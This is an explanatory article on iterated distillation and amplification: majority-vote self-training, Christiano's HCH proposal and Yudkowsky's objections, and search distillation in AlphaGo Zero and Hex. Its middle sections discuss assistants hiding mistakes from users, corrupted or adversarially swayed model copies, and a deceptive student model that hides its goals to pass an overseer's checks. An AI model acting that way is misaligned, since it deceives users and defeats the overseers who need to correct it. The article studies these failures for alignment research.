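# Iterated distillation and amplification, and what changes when search is absorbed into a model's weights

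## The basic loop of search and distillation

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a way of training an AI model by repeating two steps. The first step, amplification, gives the model more computation than usual for each problem, by letting it reason for longer, comparing several attempts, or running several copies under a person's direction. In the second step, distillation, developers train a new model to produce the amplified system's answers directly, without the extra computation. The new model then replaces the old one, and the steps repeat. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the version that goes by this name, in which a human overseer guides the amplification. Similar loops trained AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, and some language models.

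The hope is that the loop can make models more capable and let people supervise them safely. If a model gives better answers with extra computation than it does immediately, then training on those answers should produce a stronger model, which extra computation should improve in turn. A person who can judge each small step of the process might also keep control of what the model learns, even after the model becomes too capable for that person to judge unaided. Both outcomes depend on what happens to mistakes as the loop repeats.

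### The terms, in one chess position

Suppose a language model is shown a chess position and asked whether White should capture a pawn with the knight or the rook. The knight capture wins and the rook capture loses. The model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Running an input through the network's layers once is called a forward pass. A forward pass produces probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one) in a language model, or for the legal moves in a network built for a board game.

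The policy is the rule that turns a situation into probabilities over actions. Here it puts 60% on the knight and 40% on the rook. A value estimate is a number for how good a position is, such as a 70% chance that White wins. The policy proposes moves, and the value estimate scores the positions those moves lead to.

The model can answer at once, or it can first write out some reasoning, such as "if the knight takes, the queen takes back, and then the rook has an open file." This written reasoning is called a chain of thought. Each token requires another forward pass and becomes part of the input for later passes. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, point out that an early mistake in a single line of reasoning is hard to recover from. Search uses computation to explore alternatives. A program can follow both captures, try Black's replies to each, score the resulting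 positions with the value estimate and choose the capture that does better against the best defence. A simpler kind of search, called self-consistency, is to ask the model the same question several times and take the most frequent answer (*Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, 2025). Computation used to run a model, rather than to update its weights, is called inference compute.

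If each of five attempts uses 200 tokens of reasoning, the vote takes about a thousand forward passes. If the same position comes up again, the model needs another thousand, because its weights haven't changed. Distillation avoids this repeated computation. Developers train a model on many positions, each paired with its voted answer, so that it learns to give the capture without reasoning first. If the training succeeds, one forward pass produces the answer that previously took a thousand. Researchers call this internalisation, meaning that the weights now supply directly what the model earlier computed in many explicit steps.

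### The loop

In outline the procedure is short:

```
M[0] = a trained model
for n = 0, 1, 2, ...
    for each question q in a large set:
        target[q] = Amplify(M[n], q)     # slow; weights do not change
    M[n+1] = Train(questions, targets)   # learns to answer directly
```

Amplify can stand for any procedure that improves the model's performance without changing its weights. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) analyse a simple version, in which the developer samples N responses to each prompt, scores them with a measure that comes from the model itself (for instance, the probability it assigns to the whole response), and trains the model on the best ones. They describe this as amortising a large computation. The developer runs the search once, during training, so it doesn't have to be repeated each time someone uses the model.

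The case for repeating the steps is that the savings in computation compound. If amplification means five runs, M[1] stands in for five runs of M[0]. M[2] stands in for five runs of M[1], or 25 of M[0], and M[4] for 625 of M[0]. Those 625 runs never have to be done together, because each amplification uses only five runs of the latest model.

Before IDA, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) used the word distillation, in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, to mean transferring what a large network, or a group of networks, had learned into a single small one. They trained the small network on the large one's full set of probabilities, including those for wrong answers, because these show which wrong answers are close to right. On handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors, an ordinarily trained small network made 146, and a small network of the same size that also learned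 to match the large one's outputs made 74. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) defines distillation as moving knowledge from a "cumbersome" model to a "convenient" one, which is loose enough to cover both this sense and IDA's, and the looseness causes confusion. In IDA, the student can be the same size as the teacher but reaches an answer in fewer steps. Conversely, a small student that writes out its large teacher's reasoning in full is a smaller model but takes just as many steps.

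Ordinary reinforcement learning needs no stronger system to copy. The model makes attempts, a reward scores them, and training shifts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more probable. Wei and colleagues distinguish this from search, where a score guides the work on one problem and is then discarded, whereas in reinforcement learning it changes the weights and therefore every later answer. Reinforcement learning comes close to the loop of amplification and distillation when the reward is agreement with the majority of the model's own samples, because the majority vote amplifies and the weight updates gradually distill the result. Several recent experiments use this kind of training, so they are directly relevant to the loop.

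### Two rounds of voting

Take the chess question again, with the model at 60% for the right capture, and let amplification be a majority vote over five independent samples. The chance of a correct majority follows from the binomial distribution, the standard formula for the number of successes in independent trials. For five samples, each right with probability p, the chance that at least three are right is

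10p³ − 15p⁴ + 6p⁵.

At p = 0.6, the chance of exactly three right answers out of five is 34.6%, of exactly four 25.9%, and of five 7.8%, so the majority is right 68.3% of the time. If the vote runs many times and M[1] learns to reproduce its results perfectly, M[1] names the knight 68.3% of the time in a single sample. A majority of five samples from M[1] then names the knight 81.3% of the time, and M[2], trained the same way on those votes, matches that rate in a single sample.

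In a second position, the model starts with 40% probability on the right capture, and the same two rounds instead lower it to 31.7% and then 18.7%. The third row of the table below assumes that each round of training passes on only 80% of the change the vote produced.

| Chance of the right capture | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First position, perfect copying | 60.0% | 68.3% | 81.3% | 95.2% |
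| Second position, perfect copying | 40.0% | 31.7% | 18.7% | 4.8% |
| First position, 80% of each change kept | 60.0% | 66.6% | 76.5% | 88.2% |

The loop raises the probability of whichever answer is already more likely. A probability of exactly 50% stays the same, while one near 50% moves further away on the same side, with each round multiplying the distance by almost two (1.875, the slope of the formula at 50%). An average over many questions can hide this. If the model starts with a 60% chance of answering correctly on three quarters of the questions and a 40% chance on the rest, its average score rises from 55% to 59.1% after one round and 65.7% after two. Meanwhile, wrong answers become more likely on the remaining quarter, so the average can never pass 75%.

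Voting can help even though it adds no new information. Huang and colleagues accept that self-training cannot create information the model lacks, but argue that the gain is computational. If the answer were the first token of the response, a program could read the most probable answer from a single forward pass, and voting would be unnecessary. When the answer comes after a long chain of thought, this shortcut isn't available. Finding the single most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no efficient method is known, although checking how probable a given response is takes little work. Sampling and voting recover a tendency that was already in the weights but hard to compute directly, and that tendency may not favor the right answer.

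In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues prove a version of the same result for training with majority-vote rewards. If the most frequent answer stays the same from round to round and each update raises its probability, the model converges on its initial majority answer, right or wrong, and the total probability of all other answers shrinks geometrically. They also trained a small language model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for confident output rather than for votes. On 22 problems, the training only strengthened the model's initial answer, and on the other three it changed whether the answer was right. The sample is small, but the proportions are what one would expect from the arithmetic.

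The example assumes unlimited votes, so an answer that starts at 60% always rises. Real training uses a handful of samples per step, and when two answers start close together, chance can put the trailing one ahead. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, and in one case with eight samples per step, the runner-up won 30% of the time. The outcome also settles early. They counted a question as decided once an answer reached 95% probability, and among 1,792 decided questions that they went on training, no other answer overtook the winner.

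The example's larger simplification is that it treats each question separately, although all questions share one set of weights. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that at usual batch sizes a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The other questions in the batch account for the rest, and can outweigh the effect of a wrong label. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in a standard mathematics test. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would produce. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports the same tendency for a related method, though both results rest on small counts.

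The second position in the table can therefore sometimes be repaired, but only where mistakes are scattered. When Wilson and colleagues reversed 20% of the correct labels at random, the expected direction of training did not change. When they reversed the same share by one shared rule, based on response length, the agreement with correct training fell from about 1 to 0.29 (on a scale where 1 means the same direction). A misconception that affects many questions alike would act like the shared rule. Training on voted labels raised the accuracy of a 64-sample majority on the full test from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on correct labels raised it to 84.5%. Those training runs were short and used a single model.

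The third row of the table represents copying loss, which the perfect example leaves out. Hinton and colleagues measured this loss for speech recognition, in a setup similar to the five-sample vote. One network classified 58.9% of sound frames correctly, the averaged predictions of ten networks reached 61.1%, and a single network trained on those averages reached 60.8%. The student therefore kept 1.9 points of the ensemble's 2.2-point gain. They also cite a less careful attempt by another group, in which the student closed only 28% of the gap to its teacher. Such losses make the model settle more slowly on both right and wrong answers, but they don't change which answer it eventually settles on for a given question.

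The formula assumes that votes are independent. Samples from one model on one question are independent, so the formula is exact for them, and the model's blind spots show up as a low p. Votes from separately trained models don't fit this assumption as closely. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), voting worked less well on unfamiliar problems when all the voters had trained on the same self-generated data.

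### What can keep the targets right

The vote cannot tell the first chess position from the second, so something else has to. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that supervision by consensus comes from the model itself, with no independent guarantee of correctness. A modest remedy is to hold back a few questions with known answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), majority-vote training at first matched training on true answers but later collapsed, and a small labelled set was enough to show when to stop. Stopping at that point preserves the early gain but does not correct any of the training targets.

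Game results can correct a policy's mistaken judgment of a move. To compare possible captures, a program plays on many times from the position after each one and counts the wins. The rules determine who won, regardless of which move the model's policy favored. A single result is a coarse signal because it reflects the whole game, and the winner may have chosen badly on the move in question, but over many games bad moves lead to fewer wins. The loop is called expert iteration when search guided by an outside measure of success supplies the training targets.

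Outside games, the same role can be played by an answer checker, a program that tests a proposed solution. Examples are a compiler with a set of tests for code, a proof assistant for mathematics, and a numerical comparison for an integral. He and colleagues place their hopes for long-run training in such checkers, because checking is often far easier than solving and because the checker does not depend on the model. A proof assistant applies the same standard however strong the model is. But a checker verifies only what it tests. If it tests only the final answer, such as the capture of a knight in chess, it will pass a chain of thought that reached that answer for a bad reason.

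Most questions that people care about cannot be settled by a final score or a test program. If the chess model must write advice for a beginner about the position, for example, somebody has to judge which of two explanations would help more. A human overseer can correct such targets, and can also object to an answer that succeeds in a way nobody wanted. This judgement is slow and expensive, and Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, raise a more basic worry that human feedback may stop being informative as models approach human ability in a field. An overseer who cannot tell which explanation is better cannot correct the model's choice. Christiano's version of the loop responds to this difficulty by letting the overseer use copies of the model.

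## Christiano's proposal and the argument for it

Suppose a company wants an AI personal assistant that does the job better than any person could. It could train a model to imitate a good human assistant. The model would probably behave decently, because it would do roughly what that person would have done, but for the same reason it would be no better at the job. The company could instead reward the model whenever users report that they are satisfied, and let training find the behaviour that earns the most reward. This might produce an assistant far better than any person, but it might also produce one that hides its mistakes, since users who never learn of a mistake still report that they are satisfied. Reported satisfaction is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the company wants, and strong training on a proxy tends to find behaviour that scores well on it without achieving the real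 goal.

Christiano's answer, which he worked out in blog posts in 2016 and 2017, is to keep using imitation but change what the model imitates. A person with a hundred assistants can make better decisions than that person alone. So the model first learns to imitate a person, then the person works with many copies of the model, and a new model learns to imitate the whole team. Ajeya Cotra, who summarised the scheme for other researchers, compares it to AlphaGo Zero, with the person and the copies playing the role of the Go program's search.

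Christiano wants a model that tries to do what its user wants, which he calls intent alignment. An intent-aligned robot may paint a wall the wrong colour, as long as it was trying to use the colour the user wanted. He intends IDA to prevent deliberate catastrophes, but does not claim that it prevents catastrophic mistakes. He also wants the model to be corrigible, which roughly means that it helps its users and leaves them able to correct it.

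### One question in two rounds

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses Amp(M) to mean the procedure in which a human, H, answers a question with access to a model, M. In an example from Christiano, someone asks whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. M can supply the relevant facts but can't combine them into an answer. H therefore asks M how people measure solubility, then how much salt (360 grams) and how much sugar (2 kilograms) dissolve in a litre of water, and replies that sugar is about six times as soluble.

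For a harder case, suppose a town asks whether to build a flood wall or buy out the 40 houses nearest the river. H has an hour. M[0] has learned to imitate H answering simple questions, so it can give the price of a metre of flood wall but can't give useful advice on what the town should do.

In the first round, H asks M[0] how long the wall would be (800 metres), what a metre costs (£5,000) and what upkeep costs each year (£40,000), and works out that the wall would cost £6 million over fifty years. This takes most of the hour, so H's answer to the town is poor. But H also spends hours on other questions. Many are easier, such as what a wall would cost over fifty years or how often a given river floods, and Amp(M[0]) answers these well. The developers train M[1] on all these answers, and M[1] can then give a fifty-year cost at once.

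In the second round, the town's question comes up again. H gets the cost of the wall from M[1] in one query and the cost of the buyouts (£10 million) in another, and also asks how often water would come over the wall and how people in other towns felt after they had moved. H can then spend most of the hour on how much weight the town should give to residents who don't want to leave, which no earlier answer settles. M[2] learns to give the resulting advice directly. In the third round, H can use M[2] on a question of which the town's problem is only one part, such as how thirty towns along the river should share a flood budget.

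At each level, H decides what to ask and what matters in the answers, so the model's goals come from H's judgement rather than from an outside score. Hubinger notes that M can replace H on a fixed share of the questions, or on those where M is confident, with much the same effect.

### HCH

If every imitation is perfect and H always asks ten questions, M[2] stands in for a tree of 111 people. Christiano calls the result of continuing without end HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018; first posted in 2016) describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh therefore consults a copy of himself, who consults further copies, and so on down an endless tree.

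Readers pointed out gaps in the definition in the comments. If Hugh passes each question on unchanged, nobody in the tree does any work, so he must pass on only questions smaller than the one he received. More than one machine can also fit the definition. One reader imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer, which would be consistent at every level. Christiano agreed that HCH has a single meaning only if every chain of questions ends. He added that if a bad solution exists, somebody has to rule it out, and he wouldn't rely on a training method to find the good one.

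Another reader asked how much a finite version of this tree could do if it had ten levels and each person had one day and could ask ten questions. That comes to about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass each other references to longer pieces of work. He added that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

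A trained model can only approximate HCH because, as Hubinger points out, imitation reaches HCH only with infinite training data, model size and training time. A real model is trained on a limited set of questions to predict what H would say after consulting an earlier model's predictions, so its errors enter the next round's training data. Christiano therefore distinguishes HCH from its realisable versions, in which a particular learning algorithm replaces Hugh's copies. A realisable version can't be more capable than the algorithm inside it, and he said he didn't know whether it would even be as capable.

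### Imitation and approval

Distillation can work by imitation or by approval. In imitation, training pushes M towards the answers that Amp(M) gives. In approval, M proposes an answer, the human, helped by copies of M, scores it, and training pushes M towards higher scores. Christiano has called approval his preferred approach. Approval is attractive because people can often recognise a good idea that they would never have had. Someone who could not design a flood wall might still see that one design is better than another.

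But approval is a proxy. Advice on the flood wall might score well because it is right, or because it is confident and full of precise figures. Hubinger shows that the approval version does not approach HCH. Its limit is a tree in which people alternate with models, and each model maximises the approval of the people and models below it, so the presence of people in the tree is not enough to argue that it is safe. A variant in which H scores an answer by how close it comes to what H would have said before seeing it does lead back to HCH. But then H can no longer reward an idea for being better than H's own, which was the reason for using approval.

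Two design choices reduce the danger. First, H can score each answer when M gives it, without waiting to see how things turn out, so that M isn't rewarded for steering later events. Second, H would sometimes have to judge answers without the model's help, or with the help of an older version, to keep the model from manipulating the scores in ways that reward further manipulation. Christiano warned that this could happen if developers trained one model continuously and let it help score its own answers, which he expected them to do in practice because training a separate model for each round costs more.

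### The argument

Christiano, in *Iterated Amplification*, his own collection of these posts, describes the scheme as an outline into which developers can put different algorithms. The case for it rests on these premises:

- People can break hard questions into easier ones, and those into easier ones still, until they reach questions they can answer.
- If a model has good intentions, so does a person working with copies of it.
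- If that team has good intentions, so does the student it trains, because the team is more capable than the student and can notice what is wrong with it.
- The process costs little more than ordinary training and produces a model about as capable.

M[0] has good intentions because it imitates a decent person. The two middle premises imply that each round preserves those intentions, so every later model has them too. The other two premises are meant to make the result worth having.

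Christiano said in 2017 that he had not formalised these claims and that perhaps nobody could do so completely. He still gave the strategy perhaps as much as a 50% chance of eventually working for the most capable systems that learn directly which actions to take. He excluded systems that plan extensively with a model of the world, which he expected to be an obstacle. The evidence was almost entirely argument, apart from the small experiments that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei reported in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018).

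### Can people break every question down?

The flood question was easy in that H understood every part of it. Christiano proposed a much harder test. Suppose each copy of H works for one day and has never studied calculus, and the task is to write a very good textbook on general relativity. Perhaps nobody starting without calculus can learn the theory in a day. Many copies of H would then each have to understand a fragment of it, and somehow still write correct sentences about the whole. Christiano wrote that this sounded like a hard problem.

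Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar argument in 2018. He imagined workers who know arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of the day, and asked how they would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that depends on calculus. Everyday comparisons can convey some mathematical ideas, as acceleration does for second derivatives, but he knew of none that would let a beginner use the mathematics behind this method in a design. He suspected that the workers could succeed only by acting as parts of a computer, running a program that none of them understood.

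Christiano replied that the disagreement was about how far people can decompose mental work, and that simple experiments could test this. He accepted that amplification does no better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected people who thought for long enough to reach good enough answers.

A tree of people may not be able to match even that. Someone who thinks for a year can spend three months learning calculus and the rest using it. In the tree, everyone starts fresh each day, and a new concept can be passed on only if somebody writes it down well enough for a stranger to use it within hours. References to shared notes help, which is why Christiano's guess about general relativity assumed them, but someone who has only a day still has to read the notes, which may be long.

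Yudkowsky also doubted the comparison with Go. AlphaGo Zero improves because the rules determine who won. He imagined a Go network that plays slightly better the longer it runs, up to some ceiling, and a loop that keeps training new networks to reproduce its longer runs. Without a final score, the loop has no check on whether the play is still improving. Christiano's scheme replaces the final score with whatever H would conclude on reflection, so the loop can only be as good as H's thinking eventually becomes.

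### Does a well-meaning team mean well?

Yudkowsky's best-known objection borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, in which a person in a room who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules. The room as a whole can order a meal in Chinese, but the person inside has no way to get the dish they want. In the same way, thousands of kind people might each carry out a small step of a large plan that none of them understands as a whole. They couldn't tell whether the plan was kind, so their good intentions wouldn't guide it.

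Christiano answered that he had never assumed that good parts make a good whole. In his view, bad intent comes from optimisation, meaning a process that searches for whatever scores highest by some measure. If neither the individual workers nor the method of combining them introduces harmful optimisation, then nothing pushes the team towards a bad goal. He conceded that well-meaning workers can still set up a harmful search between them, and that the scheme would then face the same problem it started with.

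This reply is stronger than the objection suggests, but it restricts what H may do. H could get impressive results by asking ten thousand copies for flood plans and picking the one that sounded best. But that selects for whatever H finds most convincing, and some of the results will be mistakes that H is prone to. A careful H avoids such shortcuts and gets less done. Christiano acknowledged this tradeoff in *Humans Consulting HCH*, where he wrote that a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests. The scheme needs H to work in a way that is both careful and productive enough, and neither side has shown whether that is possible.

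Amplification can also compound occasional failures. Suppose each answer from M has a 1% chance of being corrupted, for instance because a copy of M has started working against the user, and one corrupted answer spoils everything built on it. A person who asks ten questions then gives a spoiled answer 9.6% of the time, and a model that learns to imitate the person faithfully will do the same. Christiano noticed this problem early and called the task of fixing it reliability amplification. The standard remedy in computing is to run each step three times and take the majority answer. This triples the computation but reduces the failure rate from ε to 3ε² − 2ε³, which is far smaller when ε is small.

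| Chance of a spoiled answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten questions, one copy each | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Ten questions, majority of three copies | 1% | 0.30% | 0.027% | 0.0002% |

With ten questions per person, voting lowers the failure rate from round to round as long as the initial rate is below about 3.5%. Above that, the failure rate rises even with voting. Christiano's code used approval voting, which suits written advice better than a plain majority vote because two good answers rarely match word for word.

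The table assumes failures are random. On a question that corrupts most copies, voting makes failure more likely, as it did in the chess position that the model already misjudged. Some inputs may corrupt almost every copy, such as a passage persuasive enough to sway any reader. Christiano used the term "security amplification" for the task of dealing with these inputs. He hoped each round could multiply the difficulty of finding one until nobody would come across one in practice.

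His main candidate was to show each worker only a small piece of the input, too little to mislead anyone. But workers who pass notes can together carry out any computation a computer can. A malicious input could get the team to run a harmful program even if no single worker saw anything alarming. This is Yudkowsky's objection with an attacker added. Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that this method could not work on its own.

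### What the overseer cannot see in the student

Even if the team is trustworthy, the student might not be. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine training an AI to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check that the program solves the cube, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send out phone signals.

A perfect imitation of H would avoid this, because it would have H's properties and no others. Yudkowsky considered perfect imitation the most interesting idea in the proposal but argued that it requires too much. It is harder to build a Go program whose play scholars can't distinguish from that of the nineteenth-century master Shusaku than to build one that beats him. A developer who could train perfect imitations of people would therefore already have an extremely powerful AI, and would have had no safe way to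 obtain it.

Whether an imperfect imitation can be trusted depends on how it is imperfect. Yudkowsky was willing to trust a copy of Christiano that was exactly like him except slightly less intelligent, but not one that merely passed for him in conversation, since that copy could differ from him in any way that people fail to notice.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He wanted the more capable team to examine both the student's answers and how it reached them, perhaps with the help of a second model that shares the student's weights and explains what the student is doing. He also wanted developers to look for situations in which the student would behave badly before it encountered them in use. He considered both problems hard and unsolved. He wrote that he would largely accept that his approach was doomed if someone convinced him that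 either was impossible to solve. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he is optimistic about such methods, including interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network.

Hubinger examines the same weakness as a problem of inner alignment, the question of whether a trained model is pursuing the objective its developers trained it on. A student might develop a goal of its own and give the expected answers only because that gets it through training. He considers two ways for Amp(M) to check for this. It can inspect the student each time the developers replace the model that the student imitates, but by then a deceptive student may already have learned to hide. Or the developers can train the student on the result of the check throughout, which might prevent deception from starting, but might also teach the student to pass the check without being any safer.

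Both methods assume that the overseer is stronger than the student, but Hubinger points out that this assumption can fail. The overseer is always at least as strong as the models the student has imitated, but the student can become stronger than those models if it finds a more compact way to do what they do. The scheme needs this kind of compression, because a student no more efficient than the team would take too much compute to run. Even a weaker student might evade the overseer if hiding something in a network is easier than finding it.

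If M[1] says that the flood wall will cost £6 million, H can check the figure by asking M[0] simpler questions and rebuilding it from the answers. H cannot check M[1]'s reason for giving that figure in the same way, because M[1] may have reached it by a method the team never used. The team's advantage as overseer is in answering questions, which does not by itself make it better at reading weights. Hubinger suggests looking for a simpler property that would rule out deception, such as the student choosing each answer by a fixed standard rather than by its expected consequences. Whether an overseer can verify even that is still an open problem.

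### The cost

Christiano thought a safe method would be of little use if it were much slower than unsafe ones, because other developers would use the unsafe ones. He suggested that learning from an overseer and guarding against bad behaviour might add 10% to training time. The student might need the overseer's judgement once in every 10,000 attempts, and each judgement might take as long as 1,000 attempts, which adds another 10%. He said he would be happy with that total of 20%. Training a separate model for each round would add a further 25% if each model took a fifth as long to train as the next. These figures are targets he set himself, and no experiment supports them.

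Yudkowsky recalled a much more expensive version from an earlier conversation. Developers would train a million models to be sure that at least one was imitating people honestly, look for cases where the models disagreed, and check those cases against what real people did. Christiano answered that he had since become pessimistic about this approach, and that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be fatal.

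The student also has to be good enough. Each distillation loses some ability, so progress stops at the first skill level where amplification doesn't gain more than distillation loses. Hubinger expects imitation to compete well on work that is mostly thinking and language, such as general decision-making, and less well on tasks like fine control of a robot's hands. He adds that it would fall short even on the first kind of work if that work depends on flashes of insight that no tree of people can reproduce step by step.

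Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme could not produce a trustworthy, powerful AI unless its builders already had one, though he wanted the work to continue with more funding. Christiano agreed that most of the difficulties were real but argued that other approaches would face them too. The premise about the student seems the weakest of the four. Careful methods might limit errors within the team, and experiments can show how well people break questions down. But a student that has learned to hide its aims would look the same in those experiments as one that hasn't.

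### Christiano's later work

Christiano suggested in *Iterated Amplification* that the intuitions behind the scheme might matter more than the scheme itself, and his career moved in that direction. He finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then worked at OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team. He had moved to the Alignment Research Center by the time Filan (2021) interviewed him. Later, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he discusses his research on a new kind of proof system meant to explain why a model behaves as it does. With such explanations, an overseer could examine how a student model produced its answers as well as the answers themselves. He was also urging AI companies to adopt responsible scaling policies, which tie the development of more capable models to safety measures.

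## How much search a board-game network absorbs

Christiano and Yudkowsky could only argue about how much search a model can absorb, but researchers can measure it in board games. They switch off the search in a fully trained program, let the network choose moves by itself, and see how much weaker it plays. The remaining strength comes from what training has put into the weights.

### AlphaGo Zero, step by step

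*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a program that starts with random weights and learns only from the rules of Go and games against itself. Its network takes the current board position and the seven before it, and outputs a policy, p, and a value, v. The policy gives a probability to every point on the board and to passing. The value is a number from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win).

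The amplification step is Monte Carlo tree search. The program builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time, and each addition counts as one simulation. For every move a from a position s, the program records how often the search has tried it, N(s,a), the average value of the positions it led to, Q(s,a), and the network's original probability for it, P(s,a). A simulation runs as follows:

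1. Starting from the current board, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest Q(s,a) + U(s,a), until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet.
2. The network evaluates this new position once, giving move probabilities and a value.
3. The program passes the value back along the path, adding one to each N and updating each Q.

The second term in the selection rule is

U(s,a) = c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)),

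where the sum runs over all moves b from that position and c is a constant. Q favours moves that have turned out well. U favours moves that the network likes and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as a move collects visits. Early on, the network's first impression decides where the search looks, and later the results do.

In the earlier chess position, the model gave the right capture only 40%, so voting made it less likely in every round. Suppose the network rates the positions after the right capture at +0.4 for the player and those after the wrong capture at −0.4, and c is 1. The first simulation follows the wrong capture, because the policy gives it the higher probability, and the result is bad. The next nine follow the right one. After 100 simulations, the right capture has 93 visits and the wrong one has 7. Search can therefore reverse the policy's ranking where voting could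 not, provided that the network rates the later positions more accurately than it rated the moves. If it also misrates those positions, most visits will go to the wrong capture.

The visit counts serve as the improved policy, π. For the first 30 moves of a training game the program picks moves in proportion to their visits, which keeps the games varied, and after that it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that it may try moves the network dislikes. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, z, which is 1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

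(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large weights. The left-hand term pulls the value towards the actual result. The other pulls the policy towards the visit counts, and this is the distillation step. In the chess position, it starts at 0.89 and falls to its minimum of 0.25 when the network itself gives the right capture 93%.

In each round, the best network so far played 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 simulations per move. Meanwhile, training continued on the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 training steps, the updated network played 400 games against the current best, with both using search. It became the new best only if it won more than 55% of those games. Yudkowsky found this kind of check missing from Christiano's scheme.

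After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day of training.

### The same loop in Hex

Anthony, Tian and Barber discovered the method independently and named it expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). Their first version came out after DeepMind submitted its paper but before the journal published it. They worked on Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with a chain of stones, and used roughly a hundred-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's training computation.

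Before running the loop, they tested a single distillation. The teacher was a tree search with no network to guide it. It used 10,000 simulations per move and judged positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. They trained a network on 100,000 of the teacher's decisions, then on three more batches of the same size, with the teacher choosing moves in positions the student had reached. Using one forward pass per move, the finished network won 87 of 162 games against its teacher, so it played about as well as the 10,000-simulation search.

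However, the student had probably not learned to play the same moves as the search. After the first batch, when it was 120 rating points weaker, its top move differed from the search's in 47.7% of positions. A network trained only on the search's chosen moves differed about as often but was about 50 points weaker than the one trained on the full visit counts. Like the full probabilities that Hinton and colleagues used, the counts show which alternatives were nearly as good, so the student learns to choose one of those when it misses the best move.

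Anthony and colleagues then used the network to guide the search that had trained it. The guided search won 97% of its games against the plain search. Each simulation took about twice as long, but a plain search with twice as many simulations would have won only 56% of games against the original. The network had caught up with the plain search, and using it in the search put the search ahead again. In further rounds, later networks comfortably beat the searches that had trained earlier ones. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former computer champion, when both used 10,000 iterations, and 59.3% when MoHex used 100,000.

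Networks don't always absorb search this well. Anthony and colleagues cite an earlier attempt on Atari games, where a network trained on 800,000 search decisions still played much worse than the search itself.

### With the search switched off

DeepMind trained a second, larger AlphaGo Zero for 40 days and 29 million games, then entered it in a tournament with its predecessors at five seconds per move. DeepMind also entered the network alone, without search, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated d points below an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)). The last column below applies this formula to the network alone.

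| Program | Elo rating | Expected score of the network alone against it |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 | about 1 in 211,000 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 | about 1 in 32,000 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 1.9% |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 | 37% |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 | – |

The first figure depends on results involving opponents of intermediate strength, and nobody has checked it by playing 211,000 games. Still, a gap of 2,130 points means the network alone has practically no chance against the same network with search.

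Training speed gives an estimate of the extra computation behind that gap. In training, 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds, and each simulation evaluates roughly one new position. At that speed, a five-second search would evaluate about 20,000 positions, compared with one for the network alone. The larger network was probably slower, which would reduce the number of positions searched.

The weights absorbed a good deal of search. The network started with random moves and ended up close in strength to AlphaGo Fan, which needed its own search and 176 graphics processors. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) puts the network alone at about the strength of a human professional. But the program is far stronger with search, and 40 days of training did not close that gap. Elo has no natural zero, so the absorbed share can't be expressed as a meaningful percentage.

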